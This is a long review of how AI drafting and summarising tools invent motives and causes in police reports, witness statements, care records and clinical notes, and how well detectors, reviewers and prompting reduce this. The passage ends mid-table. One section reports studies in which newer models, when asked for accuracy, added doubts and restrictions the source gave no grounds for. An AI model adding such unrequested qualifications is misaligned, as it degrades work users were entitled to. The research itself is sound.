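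In social care, a parent's supposed motive can affect where a child lives. If a summary changes "The mother missed the visit" to "The mother chose not to visit", it suggests that she did not want to see her child, when her bus may have been cancelled. An asylum claim can depend entirely on why someone fled, because the 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who fear persecution on particular grounds, such as religion or political opinion. A summary that changes the reason could therefore change the outcome.

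### Police reports drafted from sound

Draft One, one of the best-known tools for drafting police reports, is made by Axon, which also sells body cameras and Tasers. According to the digital rights group EFF, it uses a version of ChatGPT to turn the speech on a body-camera recording into a report, without using the video. The draft contains bracketed prompts where officers can add what they saw, but they can also delete the prompts. In a sample from Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, one prompt is for the officer's reason for giving a driver a warning instead of a ticket. The officer then edits and approves the report.

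The recording might contain an officer's shout of "Show me your hands!" and nothing else about what the man was doing. Both sentences about the pocket are consistent with that shout. EFF quotes a deputy police chief in Anchorage, Alaska, who points out that the software has no record of what officers saw but didn't say.

Two other weaknesses could make an invented reason more likely or more damaging. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) warns that speech-recognition software can mishear unclear audio, which compounds any errors the language model then makes. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) adds that generative AI can strengthen the sentiment of a text, so a slight bias in an incident report may become more obvious in a summary.

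Independent tests of AI report writing have looked mainly at speed and general quality. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of Draft One in the patrol division of a medium-sized police department, which found that it did not make report writing faster. In a later test, 92 experienced supervisors judged 80 reports without knowing which had been written with AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy but approved both kinds equally often. The ACLU takes this as a sign that AI is a step backwards in accuracy and usefulness. However, many kinds of mistake can lower an accuracy rating, so the result doesn't show how often the reports contained invented reasons.

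### An invented motive in a witness statement

The clearest known example of an invented motive in a legal document comes from Hertfordshire, England. In *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) studied the first version of ADA, a tool the county's police tried in domestic abuse cases. An officer interviews the victim by video call, and ADA transcribes the call and drafts a witness statement. The officer checks the draft, and the witness signs the final version. Because these statements are in the first person and should keep the witness's own words, anything the model adds looks like testimony.

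In one draft, the witness had stayed at an aunt's house "to avoid Amy". The draft also included clear weather and an unobstructed view of Amy and someone called Jordan outside the house. According to the users' error log, the interview contained none of this detail.

A prosecutor could use the motive to present the witness as frightened of Amy, while a defence lawyer could use it to argue that the witness had a grudge against her. The unobstructed view also matters, because courts consider viewing conditions when judging whether an identification is reliable. Police statements often cover these conditions for that reason, so the model may have reproduced a standard passage. In another draft, the model wrote that a man had "a known history of violence", which the interview did not mention.

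Walley and Glasspoole-Bird do not report how many drafts contained additions like these. They write that hallucinations became easier to prevent as the project went on, and that spotting an addition depends partly on the interviewer's memory.

Their report includes extracts from two statements based on one interview, the first drafted by ADA and the second written by an officer. They differ on several points:

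| Detail | ADA's draft | Officer's statement |
|---|---|---|
| What led to the assault | he was angry that she had locked her phone | she had refused to give him more money |
| How he stopped her emergency call | he took the phone and ended the call | he knocked the phone out of her hand |
| When the assault happened | a Sunday morning | Sunday 18 February 2024 |

The evaluators do not say which cause is right, and both may be, because the officer's version also includes the man trying to take her phone. If so, each writer picked one cause from a longer account and neither invented anything. Only someone with the recording could tell, and Walley and Glasspoole-Bird doubt that a busy officer would check even the account of the phone call.

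### From the statement to the sentence

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) examines how such additions could affect later stages of a case. It lists 17 risks of using language models in 15 police tasks in England and Wales, with 42 examples. Most of the examples are hypothetical, so the review describes how harm could happen but does not estimate how often it does.

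An invented addition to a witness statement can make a weak case look strong enough to prosecute. It can also undermine a strong case if the defence uses it to question the witness's reliability. Correcting the statement before the witness signs it doesn't remove this danger because, as Calder and colleagues explain, the police should still list the faulty draft among the unused material. A defence lawyer who found "to avoid Amy" in that draft could suggest that the witness had changed their story, although the witness never said those words.

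Guilty pleas settle 73% of cases in magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court. Without a trial, nobody cross-examines the witnesses, and the court may rely on a summary of the case when it decides the sentence. If a model has copied an invented motive from a statement into that summary, the sentence could be too harsh or too lenient. The same error could later influence a risk assessment, the choice of prison or a parole decision.

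In 2025, the authorities in Birmingham banned fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match, partly because of inaccurate police intelligence. Calder and colleagues quote a letter in which the chief constable blames Microsoft Copilot for an error in that intelligence about a match between Maccabi and West Ham. The error was about an event rather than anyone's motives.

There is no known published court or asylum case whose outcome depended on a reason a model had added. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, since the people involved may not know that a model drafted the record.

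### Adding the picture

Future tools may use video as well as sound, which would give them some evidence of whether a hand went into a pocket. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four experimental systems of this kind on 27 publicly released body-camera recordings from British police, totalling 118 minutes. The systems listed events such as an arrest or the use of a Taser, and another model judged whether the recording supported each event. Its judgements matched human ones on 96 of the 100 events the researchers compared.

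Between 13.6% and 29.5% of the reported events lacked support, depending on the system. These figures include events that were only partly supported, uncertain or duplicated. Mustafa and Husain stress that an unsupported event may still have happened, because a camera doesn't capture everything. Most of the footage came from news outlets and shows unusually serious incidents, so the rates don't apply to routine police work.

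The scores cover what happened but not why it happened. The best system includes a component designed to describe causes, but the researchers did not measure whether the causes it described were correct.

The figures for speech are more relevant to intent. The systems missed the speech or assigned it to the wrong kind of speaker for 27.7% to 47.6% of utterances. Suppose an officer with a Taser shouts "I will use this", and the record attributes the words to the man in front of him. The man now appears to have made a threat, although the model invented no words. The true rate of such misattributions could be higher, because the test distinguished only between officers, members of the public and others, so attributing a bystander's threat to a suspect would not count as an error.

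### Suicidal thoughts that nobody mentioned

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, published a study of AI transcription tools in social work in February 2026. Most of these tools also write summaries or draft documents. The researchers held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article about the study, the Institute's associate director reports that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025 (Parker, 2026).

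In CELCIS's webinar on children's care, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, one of the Institute's researchers, described the most serious error. An AI-generated record said that someone had symptoms of suicidal ideation, although the conversation had not touched on the subject. A social worker noticed the passage and deleted it before the record reached the authority's system. The Christian charity CARE (2026) writes that such false warnings have appeared in official records, but the one Bruff described did not.

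An invented feeling of this kind might have led colleagues to arrange urgent help that the person did not need. If the person was a parent, it might have led a court to doubt whether they could safely look after a child.

Some records missed a real explanation instead of adding a false one. Interviewees described documents that mentioned the weather or someone's pets when the important point was that parents' intense arguments were distressing their child. If a summary leaves out the arguments, the next social worker may look for another cause of the child's distress.

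Interviews like these can establish that an error occurs and how people deal with it, but not how often it occurs, because the researchers did not check a sample of records against the recordings. Interviewees can report only mistakes that someone noticed, and people who agree to be interviewed may differ from their colleagues.

Bruff said that none of the interviewees thought AI errors were getting through in their own records, but that some were worried about errors they saw in colleagues' work. The careless colleagues may not have been among the interviewees. Some interviewees had probably also missed errors in their own records. Local authorities have little data that could settle the question because their evaluations tend to measure time saved, not the quality of the records.

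It is also unclear how much weight a court should give to an AI-drafted care record, or who is responsible if an error leads to a wrong decision. For now, the risk falls largely on social workers, who could face "professional or legal repercussions", according to BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. Some authorities have banned the tools from statutory work, and some police forces have banned them from joint meetings with social workers and children.

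### Time saved and time spent checking

Most of the social workers in the Institute's study wanted to keep these tools despite the errors. Parker writes that social workers spend only about 20% of their week in direct contact with the people they support. Interviewees reported saving from an occasional two or three minutes to half the time they spent on documents. Some could keep to normal working hours for the first time in years. At the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, said a pilot there had saved staff up to nine hours a week on average.

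These figures shouldn't be dismissed just because they come mainly from users and managers. Overworked social workers also make mistakes, and Parker suggests that a carefully used tool might produce notes at least as good as theirs. The time saved depends on how thoroughly people check the drafts. Some interviewees took two minutes, while others went through every line and saved no time.

The evidence from policing is less favourable. Murphy and O'Brien (2024), in *Cops are using AI to write reports*, describe an Oklahoma City sergeant who let AI write a first draft that would normally have taken him 30 to 45 minutes. But the randomised trial found no gain in speed, and a trial by the Anchorage police found no significant time savings. In Hertfordshire, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird estimated that ADA added 18.5 minutes per incident, although officers were still helping to develop the tool and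 expected a later version to be faster.

The tools may also improve the source. Social workers and police officers said they could pay more attention to the person in front of them when they didn't have to take notes, and one Hertfordshire officer felt this led to better questions. If a social worker has time to ask a mother why she missed a visit, her answer will be on the recording, and the model can report the reason she gave.

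### Drafts, disclosure and correction

A California law, SB 524, has governed AI-drafted police reports since January 2026. Section 13663 of the state's Penal Code requires a report to name the AI program and state that AI wrote all or part of the text. According to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 524*, the officer must also sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. The police must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, and must identify the footage used to write it, according to a California Senate press release.

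If the model's first draft says "He reached for a weapon" and the officer leaves the sentence in, the officer has certified an inference as a fact. The notice on the report doesn't show which words the model wrote, but a defence lawyer who obtains the draft can see that the model wrote this sentence and compare it with the recording. Without the draft, nobody could tell whether the officer or the model had added the claim about the weapon. Axon told Ars Technica that Draft One followed the usual police practice of saving only the final report (*Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*).

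Under the California law, an AI draft is also not an officer's statement, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill. If the officer changes "for a weapon" to "into his pocket", a lawyer should not be able to present the draft as the officer's earlier account. Witnesses in England and Wales have no such clear protection. Police in Hertfordshire had to disclose every version of an ADA statement, which meant at least three extra documents in a case that went to court. Calder and colleagues find no consensus on how the legal system should treat such drafts.

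The General Data Protection Regulation, in both its EU and UK versions, requires organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data, and people can ask them to do so. UK law defines inaccurate data as incorrect or misleading about a matter of fact. A mother whose file says that she "chose not to visit" could therefore ask the council to correct it. She would struggle to prove the statement wrong, since a missed visit looks the same in the file whatever the reason. Getting a correction would be harder still if the file presented the motive as the social worker's opinion, since an opinion isn't inaccurate just because she disagrees with it.

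Police records come under separate rules, the EU's Law Enforcement Directive and Part 3 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018. Both require the police, as far as possible, to distinguish data based on facts from data based on personal assessments. Of all these rules, this requirement is the most directly relevant to an inference recorded as fact. Under it, "The officer believed he was reaching for a weapon" would be preferable to "He reached for a weapon". But if the model made the inference, it isn't anyone's personal assessment, and attributing it to the officer would be a second error unless the officer actually believed it.

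Under the directive's preamble, the accuracy requirement for statements in judicial proceedings covers whether someone made the statement, not whether it is true. This is close to a test of faithfulness. "To avoid Amy" would fail it because the witness never said so, even if avoiding Amy was the real reason for staying with the aunt. An invented motive can still stay on file after everyone agrees it is wrong. If the police have to keep a record as evidence, both sets of rules require them to restrict its use instead of erasing it, and the UK act also requires restriction instead of correction.

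## Can automatic checks and human reviewers find invented explanations?

Automatic checks find some invented explanations, but they miss many and also flag statements that are fine. Careful readers miss many too. None of the studies below reports how often a check catches invented motives, and most of the evidence concerns broader classes of error, such as unsupported inferences.

### Four checks on one sentence

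The main kinds of check would each treat the sentence "Frustrated by the delay, Mr Hill refused to wait" differently.

An *entailment classifier* is a model that decides whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for this sentence and the ward note is "neither". Many of these classifiers compare a summary with one source sentence at a time, and the closest match here is "He left the ward at 9:20". Leaving doesn't entail refusing to wait, but a classifier could still give the pair a high score because people who refuse to wait usually leave. Someone also has to choose the score at which a sentence counts as supported.

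A *question-answering check* generates questions from the summary and looks for the answers in the source. If it generates "What frustrated Mr Hill?", the summary's answer is "the delay", which isn't in the note, so the check should flag the phrase. But it might generate "How did Mr Hill react to the delay?", which presupposes the delay. If it accepts "He left the ward" as the answer, it won't flag the delay.

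A *language-model judge* reads both texts and follows written instructions. It can assess the whole note at once and explain which words lack support, but its verdict depends heavily on the instructions, as Fox and colleagues found in their audit of AI scribes. Some judges first split the summary into separate claims. If the list includes "Mr Hill was frustrated" and "Mr Hill refused to wait" but omits "There was a delay", the judge never checks whether there was a delay.

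The remaining method is to check for *disagreement among repeated outputs*. The same model summarises the note several times, and a program measures how much the summaries differ in meaning. If one summary gives frustration as Mr Hill's reason and another gives an appointment elsewhere, the model is probably guessing. The program doesn't compare the summaries with the note, so it can't show whether the note supports a reason that appears every time.

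### Older detectors and guesses about families

Ferracane and colleagues also tested whether detectors could find the errors in their dialogue summaries, including the circumstantial inferences. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty summaries that a detector flags and the share of sound summaries that it passes. A detector that labels every summary the same way scores 50%.

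| Detector | Summaries by older models | Summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval (question answering) | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 45.0% | 39.8% |
| SummaC-ZS (entailment) | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| SummaC-Conv (entailment) | 51.2% | 46.9% |
| ChatGPT, one yes-or-no question | 72.1% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT, one search for unsupported passages | 72.2% | 64.8% |
| ChatGPT, a separate search for each error type | 75.6% | 70.3% |

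On the GPT-4 and Alpaca summaries, all four older detectors did slightly worse than chance. The ChatGPT methods, which had four worked examples in the prompt, did better, but each scored lower on these summaries than on those by older models. These lower scores fit the idea that plausible guesses are harder to detect than cruder mistakes, although different people also annotated the two sets of summaries.

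In the best method, ChatGPT first searches the summary once for each error type, with a definition of that type in the prompt. It then rates the support for each suspicious passage from 1 to 5, and any passage that scores below 5 counts as an error. Ferracane and colleagues report that this notably improved the detection of circumstantial inferences, but the text gives no figure.

Finding the exact words that were wrong was much harder than judging a whole summary. In the GPT-4 and Alpaca summaries, 35.6% of the passages marked by the best method matched the linguists' markings, and the method found 31.1% of what the linguists had marked. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 33.2 out of 100, compared with 8.5 for QAFactEval. The two linguists scored only 66.9 against each other, so some of the shortfall probably reflects disagreement over what counts as an error or where it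 begins.

The prompt's definition may also fit Mr Hill's case poorly. It describes a circumstantial inference as information that the speakers often leave out because they both know it. That fits "their son", but the nurse had no such reason for leaving out Mr Hill's frustration, since her readers didn't already know about it. ChatGPT might still catch "frustrated" in another search, such as the one for logical errors.

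### A judge that sees marked examples

Language-model judges do better when they can see how people marked similar summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge, called FaithJudge. It uses the FaithBench collection, which has ten summaries of each article. Before judging one summary, the model reads the other nine, along with the passages annotators marked and the labels they chose.

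With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. The best method without marked examples, which used the same model, reached 68.8%. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries annotators had labeled "unwanted" and passed 176 of the 203 they had found consistent.

Those figures leave out the borderline summaries. FaithJudge passed 50 of the 84 summaries whose worst addition was "benign", meaning that readers would accept it, and 29 of the 67 whose worst was "questionable". When the researchers added "benign" as a third verdict, FaithJudge chose it for only ten of the 84. Annotators could easily label an invented motive "benign" or "questionable", so the 84.0% may overstate how well FaithJudge would do on a case like Mr Hill's frustration.

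FaithJudge also needs people to have marked other summaries of the same text. That is practical for comparing new models on a fixed set of articles, which is what Tamber and colleagues designed it for. But a hospital using it on ward notes would have to pay someone to mark several summaries of each note before the judge could check a new summary of that note.

### Newer detectors and unsupported inferences

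Detectors have improved since then, but they still struggle to mark the right words. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, compared seven detectors on 6,461 examples, more than half of them summaries. A model trained on the RAGTruth collection had the best overall score for marking unsupported words, an F1 of 0.518 out of 1. It scored 0.835 on summaries from RAGTruth but only 0.469 on all the summaries in the test. GPT-5-mini, using only a prompt, scored 0.498 overall and was more consistent across tasks. Huang and Lane found that even the most capable model had difficulty reliably detecting subtle unsupported content.

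Summaries of conversations seem particularly difficult to check. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a test in several languages, models detected hallucinations less accurately in dialogue summaries than in answers to questions. For errors about names and other specific items, accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower in the summaries.

Three recent tests come closer to measuring whether invented explanations can be found. In *LongNovel*, errors about events and numbers were the easiest to find, with the best models catching 78.71% and 82.81% of them. Even blatant causal errors were harder to find.

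*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) includes a class for unsupported inferences in answers to financial questions. Only 454 answers belonged in this class, but the detector put 1,072 there. It found 74% of the real cases, and only 31% of its labels for this class were right. Many of the wrongly labeled answers did have errors of other kinds, but a reviewer would still have to work out what was wrong with each one.

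The highest score comes from a setting with unusually well-organized evidence. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) tests a system that checks claims made by AI agents, programs that use software tools to carry out tasks. The system keeps a "receipt" of what each tool returned and compares the agent's claims with it. It caught 82.3% of inferences that the agent had stated as fact, while a check for consistency among repeated answers caught 55%. But the system relies partly on the agent to label its own inferences, and a ward note has no such labels.

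### Ten summaries with the same invented reason

*Semantic entropy* is a common measure of disagreement among repeated outputs. A program collects *N* outputs, sorts them into clusters with the same meaning and calculates the share *p*ₖ of outputs in each cluster *k*. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, give the standard formula:

> semantic entropy = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

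Suppose a model summarises the ward note ten times, and the program sorts the summaries by the reason they give for Mr Hill's departure:

| Ten summaries | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ten say he was frustrated | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
| five say he was frustrated, five that the nurse sent him home | −(0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5) | 0.693 |
| four, three, two and one give four different reasons | −(0.4 × ln 0.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) | 1.280 |
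| ten say only that he left at 9:20 | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |

The five-five split is a useful warning, since the note supports neither reason. But ten summaries that all invent the same reason score zero, just as ten faithful ones do. A model that strongly associates leaving a ward with frustration could pass this check every time.

Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY found that this blind spot can be very large. They had a language model write 200 fictional financial texts designed to provoke errors, and other models summarised each text ten times. In 99% of the cases with a hallucination, all ten summaries fell into one cluster, so the semantic entropy was zero. Standard semantic entropy scored 0.504 for summaries by GPT-4.1-mini and 0.492 for those by GPT-5.4, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

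The program compared whole summaries, and two long summaries can have very similar overall meanings even if only one contains an invented cause. The 99% therefore doesn't mean that the ten summaries nearly always repeated the same error. A program that compared individual claims might detect a cause invented in only some of the summaries. A version that used degrees of similarity instead of clusters scored 0.750 for GPT-5.4 but only 0.468 for GPT-4.1-mini, so it isn't dependable either.

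Some of the financial texts are much like the ward note. The instructions for a class called "Causal Fabrication" require at least two pairs of events that are related in time or theme but have no stated causal link. The text must avoid words such as "because", and according to the instructions, a summariser will probably write that one event led to the other. This is almost exactly the test needed for invented causes. However, Pawar and colleagues publish no results by error type, so their study doesn't show how often models added a cause or whether any detector flagged it. The labels also came from GPT-4.1, not from people.

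*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) likewise concludes that measures of uncertainty are weak when a model makes the same error confidently and consistently. The most direct check is then to compare the output with outside evidence. For a summary, that evidence is the source, which is usually available when the model writes the draft.

### Errors that are obvious once shown

People who compare a summary with its source can wrongly agree that it is faithful. In one short story, a narrator asks a woman to be his valentine, then kills her and cuts out her heart to eat. The summary says he dreams of finding love. Three annotators checked the summary sentence by sentence, but the standard procedure missed the error, which is obvious once pointed out.

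The example comes from *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), which collected 96 summaries of 32 short stories from Reddit. The stories averaged 767 words. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of the three annotators marked the same sentence. By this rule, 63.5% of the summaries were faithful. The annotators' agreement was 0.85 out of a possible 1, which many researchers would take as a sign of reliable labels.

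The researchers then looked for errors in two other ways. In one, three of them reviewed every summary and discussed their disagreements, which took about ten hours. Before the discussion, all three had agreed on only 46% of the labels. In the other, GPT-4 listed possible errors, and three new annotators decided whether each one was real. After the researchers removed false errors from the GPT-4 set and merged all the results, only 37.5% of the summaries still counted as faithful. The original annotators had found 35 of the 60 unfaithful summaries.

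GPT-4's suggestions helped annotators notice small additions. One summary says that a rescue team "was about to leave" when the radio came on, and only the annotators with GPT-4's list caught this. But the suggestions also convinced annotators that some correct statements were wrong. In one story, a woman curses the narrator's father and the narrator suffers as a result. GPT-4 suggested that it was wrong to call the narrator a victim of the curse, and the annotators agreed. A highlighting tool could therefore help a nurse notice the word "frustrated", but it could also lead her to delete true statements if it highlights too much.

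Comparing several models would not have caught every invented feeling. In another story, the narrator visits the grave of a mother who had been cruel, and summaries by three different models all describe the visit as fond or comforting. If a hospital used three models to summarise Mr Hill's case and all three summaries described him as frustrated, this could just mean that the models share a tendency to describe patients that way.

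The automatic detectors did worse than people. The best one split each summary into claims, had GPT-4 check them, and reached a balanced accuracy of 65.3% against the merged labels. It caught about half of the unfaithful summaries that at least one group of people had missed. The share of summaries judged faithful ranged from 18% to 97%, depending on the detector.

Subbiah and colleagues studied summaries of fiction, using paid annotators and models that are now old. Stories leave more room for interpretation than ward notes, so the share of errors missed doesn't apply to hospitals. The result still shows that agreement among reviewers is weak evidence that a summary contains no invented explanations.

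### Readers who see only the summary

Most readers never compare a summary with its source. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) studied how summaries might influence such readers. Four language models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews, and GPT-4o-mini classified each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, 21.86% of summaries differed in tone from their source.

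In one example, a buyer likes a tablet's apps and wallpaper but returns it because it has too little storage. GPT-4o-mini rated the review neutral and the summary negative. A shopper who read only the summary might be less likely to buy the tablet, and earlier research suggests that product descriptions can affect such decisions. But Alessa and colleagues measured the tone of the texts and left studying people's decisions to later work, so their results don't show that AI summaries changed what anyone bought.

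These findings are even weaker evidence about professional reviewers. An omission can change a summary's tone without any invented feeling or motive. A shopper also has no reason to look for errors in a summary, whereas a doctor who signs a note is responsible for it and may remember the consultation.

### What doctors catch before they sign

The most direct evidence on whether doctors catch inventions comes from a single passage. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each used that draft to write a discharge note. Five removed the false procedures, and the least experienced left them in.

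Five out of six is encouraging, but one error is too few to estimate a catch rate. A splint is also easier to check than a motive, because it is a physical object and other records may mention it. If a draft says that a patient stopped his tablets "because he felt well", his doctor has to remember whether he gave that reason. She may think he did, since people sometimes remember an inferred cause as something they witnessed.

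*For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Invented reasons are probably harder for reviewers to spot, because they usually fit the surrounding text, while mistranscribed words often make no sense in their sentence.

In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 141 British GPs who used AI scribes reported how they dealt with errors in their notes. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of it, 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. These answers cover only the errors that the GPs noticed, so a GP who overlooks most invented reasons could honestly report that they are rare.

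To measure what doctors miss, researchers would need to give them drafts with known errors, including plausible but invented motives, and compare those drafts with the notes the doctors sign. The discharge study did this by accident for one false procedure. None of these figures covers police officers, who may have to check an invented intention against their memory hours after the event.

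## What reduces invented explanations?

The most promising measure so far is to rewrite a finished summary so that it leaves open whatever the source leaves open, although researchers have tested this only on stories. Quoting the source beside each claim also helps, partly because people can then check the claims faster. Asking a model to be accurate is easy, but in one large test it made most models' summaries less faithful. Researchers didn't count invented causes or motives separately in any of these tests, so we can't tell how well any measure would work against an invented motive such as "Frustrated by the delay".

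### Asking for accuracy

For *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) had ten models write 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category instead of the people studied, used the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one paper reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide "was superior to placebo" in controlling young patients' blood sugar over 26 weeks, but Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

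Some models received three versions of the request. One asked only for a summary, one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, although only 20 of the abstracts did.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Warning against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
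| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Overall, the warning nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), with Claude as the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as trying not to think of a pink elephant tends to make people think of one. They did not test this explanation and tried only one wording of the warning.

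The study measured how widely a conclusion applies, so it is only indirect evidence about invented causes. But a summary can both overgeneralize a conclusion and invent a cause. One abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, and ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "lowers" the risk. Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but it also turns an association into a cause. They do not report how often summaries made both errors.

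Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of requests on newer models, but these models still overstate evidence. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had a model compare the main conclusions of AI-written research reports with the documents they cited. About a quarter of GPT Sol 5.6's conclusions and roughly half of Claude Opus 5.5's were materially stronger or broader than the evidence. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 preferred sweeping statements for reporting science, while human respondents disliked them.

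Newer models can also become too cautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models revise paragraphs from computer science papers. When asked for scientific accuracy, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 added doubts and restrictions that the paragraph gave no grounds for. When asked only to polish, they added no more of these than the original writers had.

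Some of this caution was useful. Two PhD students compared GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers and found that most of the claims it withdrew had been overstated. But they judged most of the added qualifications they checked to be redundant, and readers in a small study found text harder to read after it was revised to satisfy a critical reviewer. These models were revising rather than summarising, but a ward summary could have the same problems. For example, "The nurse's remarks do not establish that he was upset" introduces the subject of his mood, which the note never mentions.

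A more specific instruction tells the model what to write when the source has nothing to report. *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* describes a prompt with a fixed code for abstracts that contain no findings, so that a model doesn't have to invent any. On a ward, a model could use "Reason not recorded" in the same way. But every model in that study received the same prompt, so the results can't show whether the code stopped models from inventing findings.

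Instructions about style can do harm that automatic scores miss. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, eight models wrote plain-language documents for cancer patients. Prompts that steered the style improved every model's automatic scores, but experts found critical errors in 10 of 25 documents, up from 5 of 25 with a simpler prompt. That difference could be due to chance.

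### Temperature and extra reasoning

Developers can also change how a model generates the summary, most simply by adjusting its *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses each token. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely token. After "Mr Hill left the ward", it would therefore end the sentence if a full stop were more likely than "because", but it would start an explanation every time if "because" were more likely.

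In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Lowering the temperature doesn't require longer text or more computing time, but users can't change it in many chat products.

Letting a model reason before it writes has less predictable effects. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 with eight strategies, such as planning the summary, extracting key sentences first, or criticising and revising a draft. It also tested three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5. The tests used 100 documents from each of eight collections, including news, dialogue, novels and scientific papers.

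The eight strategies often made summaries more like the human-written ones but somewhat less faithful to their sources, and a plain request frequently did as well or better. The reasoning models scored highest on automatic measures of faithfulness. Human raters also gave GPT-5 the best faithfulness score of the five systems they assessed (4.42), but the worst conciseness score (3.17). GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in many ways besides its reasoning, so we can't conclude from this comparison that reasoning made it more faithful.

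Varying the amount of reasoning within one model is a better test. When Yuan and Zhang raised GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to high, its faithfulness scores fell on all three collections they tried. Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were mixed. On scientific papers, one faithfulness score rose from 0.88 without reasoning to 0.98 with a moderate amount, then fell to 0.75 with the largest amount, where a different score was highest. More reasoning therefore does not reliably improve faithfulness, and it may give a model more opportunity to invent explanations.

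One of Yuan and Zhang's examples seems to include an invented purpose. A cookery guide recommends cutting vegetables into pieces of fairly uniform size. GPT-4.1, which had summarised the guide in sections and then combined the results, wrote that this was "to ensure even cooking and presentation". The extract that Yuan and Zhang print from the guide does not give this purpose.

Copying sentences from the source leaves less room for invented explanations. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) reports that extractive summaries were the most faithful on an automatic check, while extracting sentences and then rewriting them was nearly as faithful and came closer to the reference answers. However, Yuan and Zhang's human raters gave the extract-then-rewrite approach the lowest faithfulness score of the five systems, 3.98, and only 2.77 for completeness, because the extraction step had dropped important content.

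### Blanks, quotations and labels

A record can also mark where information is missing. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an Axon system that drafts police reports from body-camera speech. Where the transcript lacks a detail, the model writes an INSERT statement for the officer to complete. The software requires the officer to edit every INSERT statement before continuing, and the officer must then sign the report.

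It makes sense that these blanks would help, because they give the model something acceptable to write instead of a guess. Kulkarni and colleagues had 24 experts assess 113 pairs of reports, with one report in each pair written using the whole system and the other without it. Average scores for terminology and coherence were significantly higher with the system. Completeness rose only from 3.73 to 3.83 and objectivity from 4.11 to 4.12, and neither difference was significant. Because the study did not compare drafts that had the blanks with drafts in ordinary prose, it can't show whether the blanks prevented any inventions.

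A badly worded blank could itself cause an invented explanation. "[INSERT: why he reached for the weapon]" presupposes that there was a weapon, and "[INSERT: his reason for leaving]" requires a reason the officer may not know. An officer in a hurry might fill in a guess. A safer blank would accept "not known" as an answer, and those words would stay in the final report.

Another option is to attach a quotation to every claim. In *Attributable by Construction*, Guan (2026) built a system that summarises several news articles in stages. A model first splits each article into short claims and copies the words that support each one. A program looks for those words in the article and discards the claim if it can't find them. The model writes the summary from the remaining claims and links every sentence to its quotations. Finally, the same model splits each sentence of the summary into separate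 facts, and a different model checks whether the quotations support all of them.

Three annotators checked 255 claims from each of three systems:

| System | Claims fully supported | Checking time per claim |
|---|---|---|
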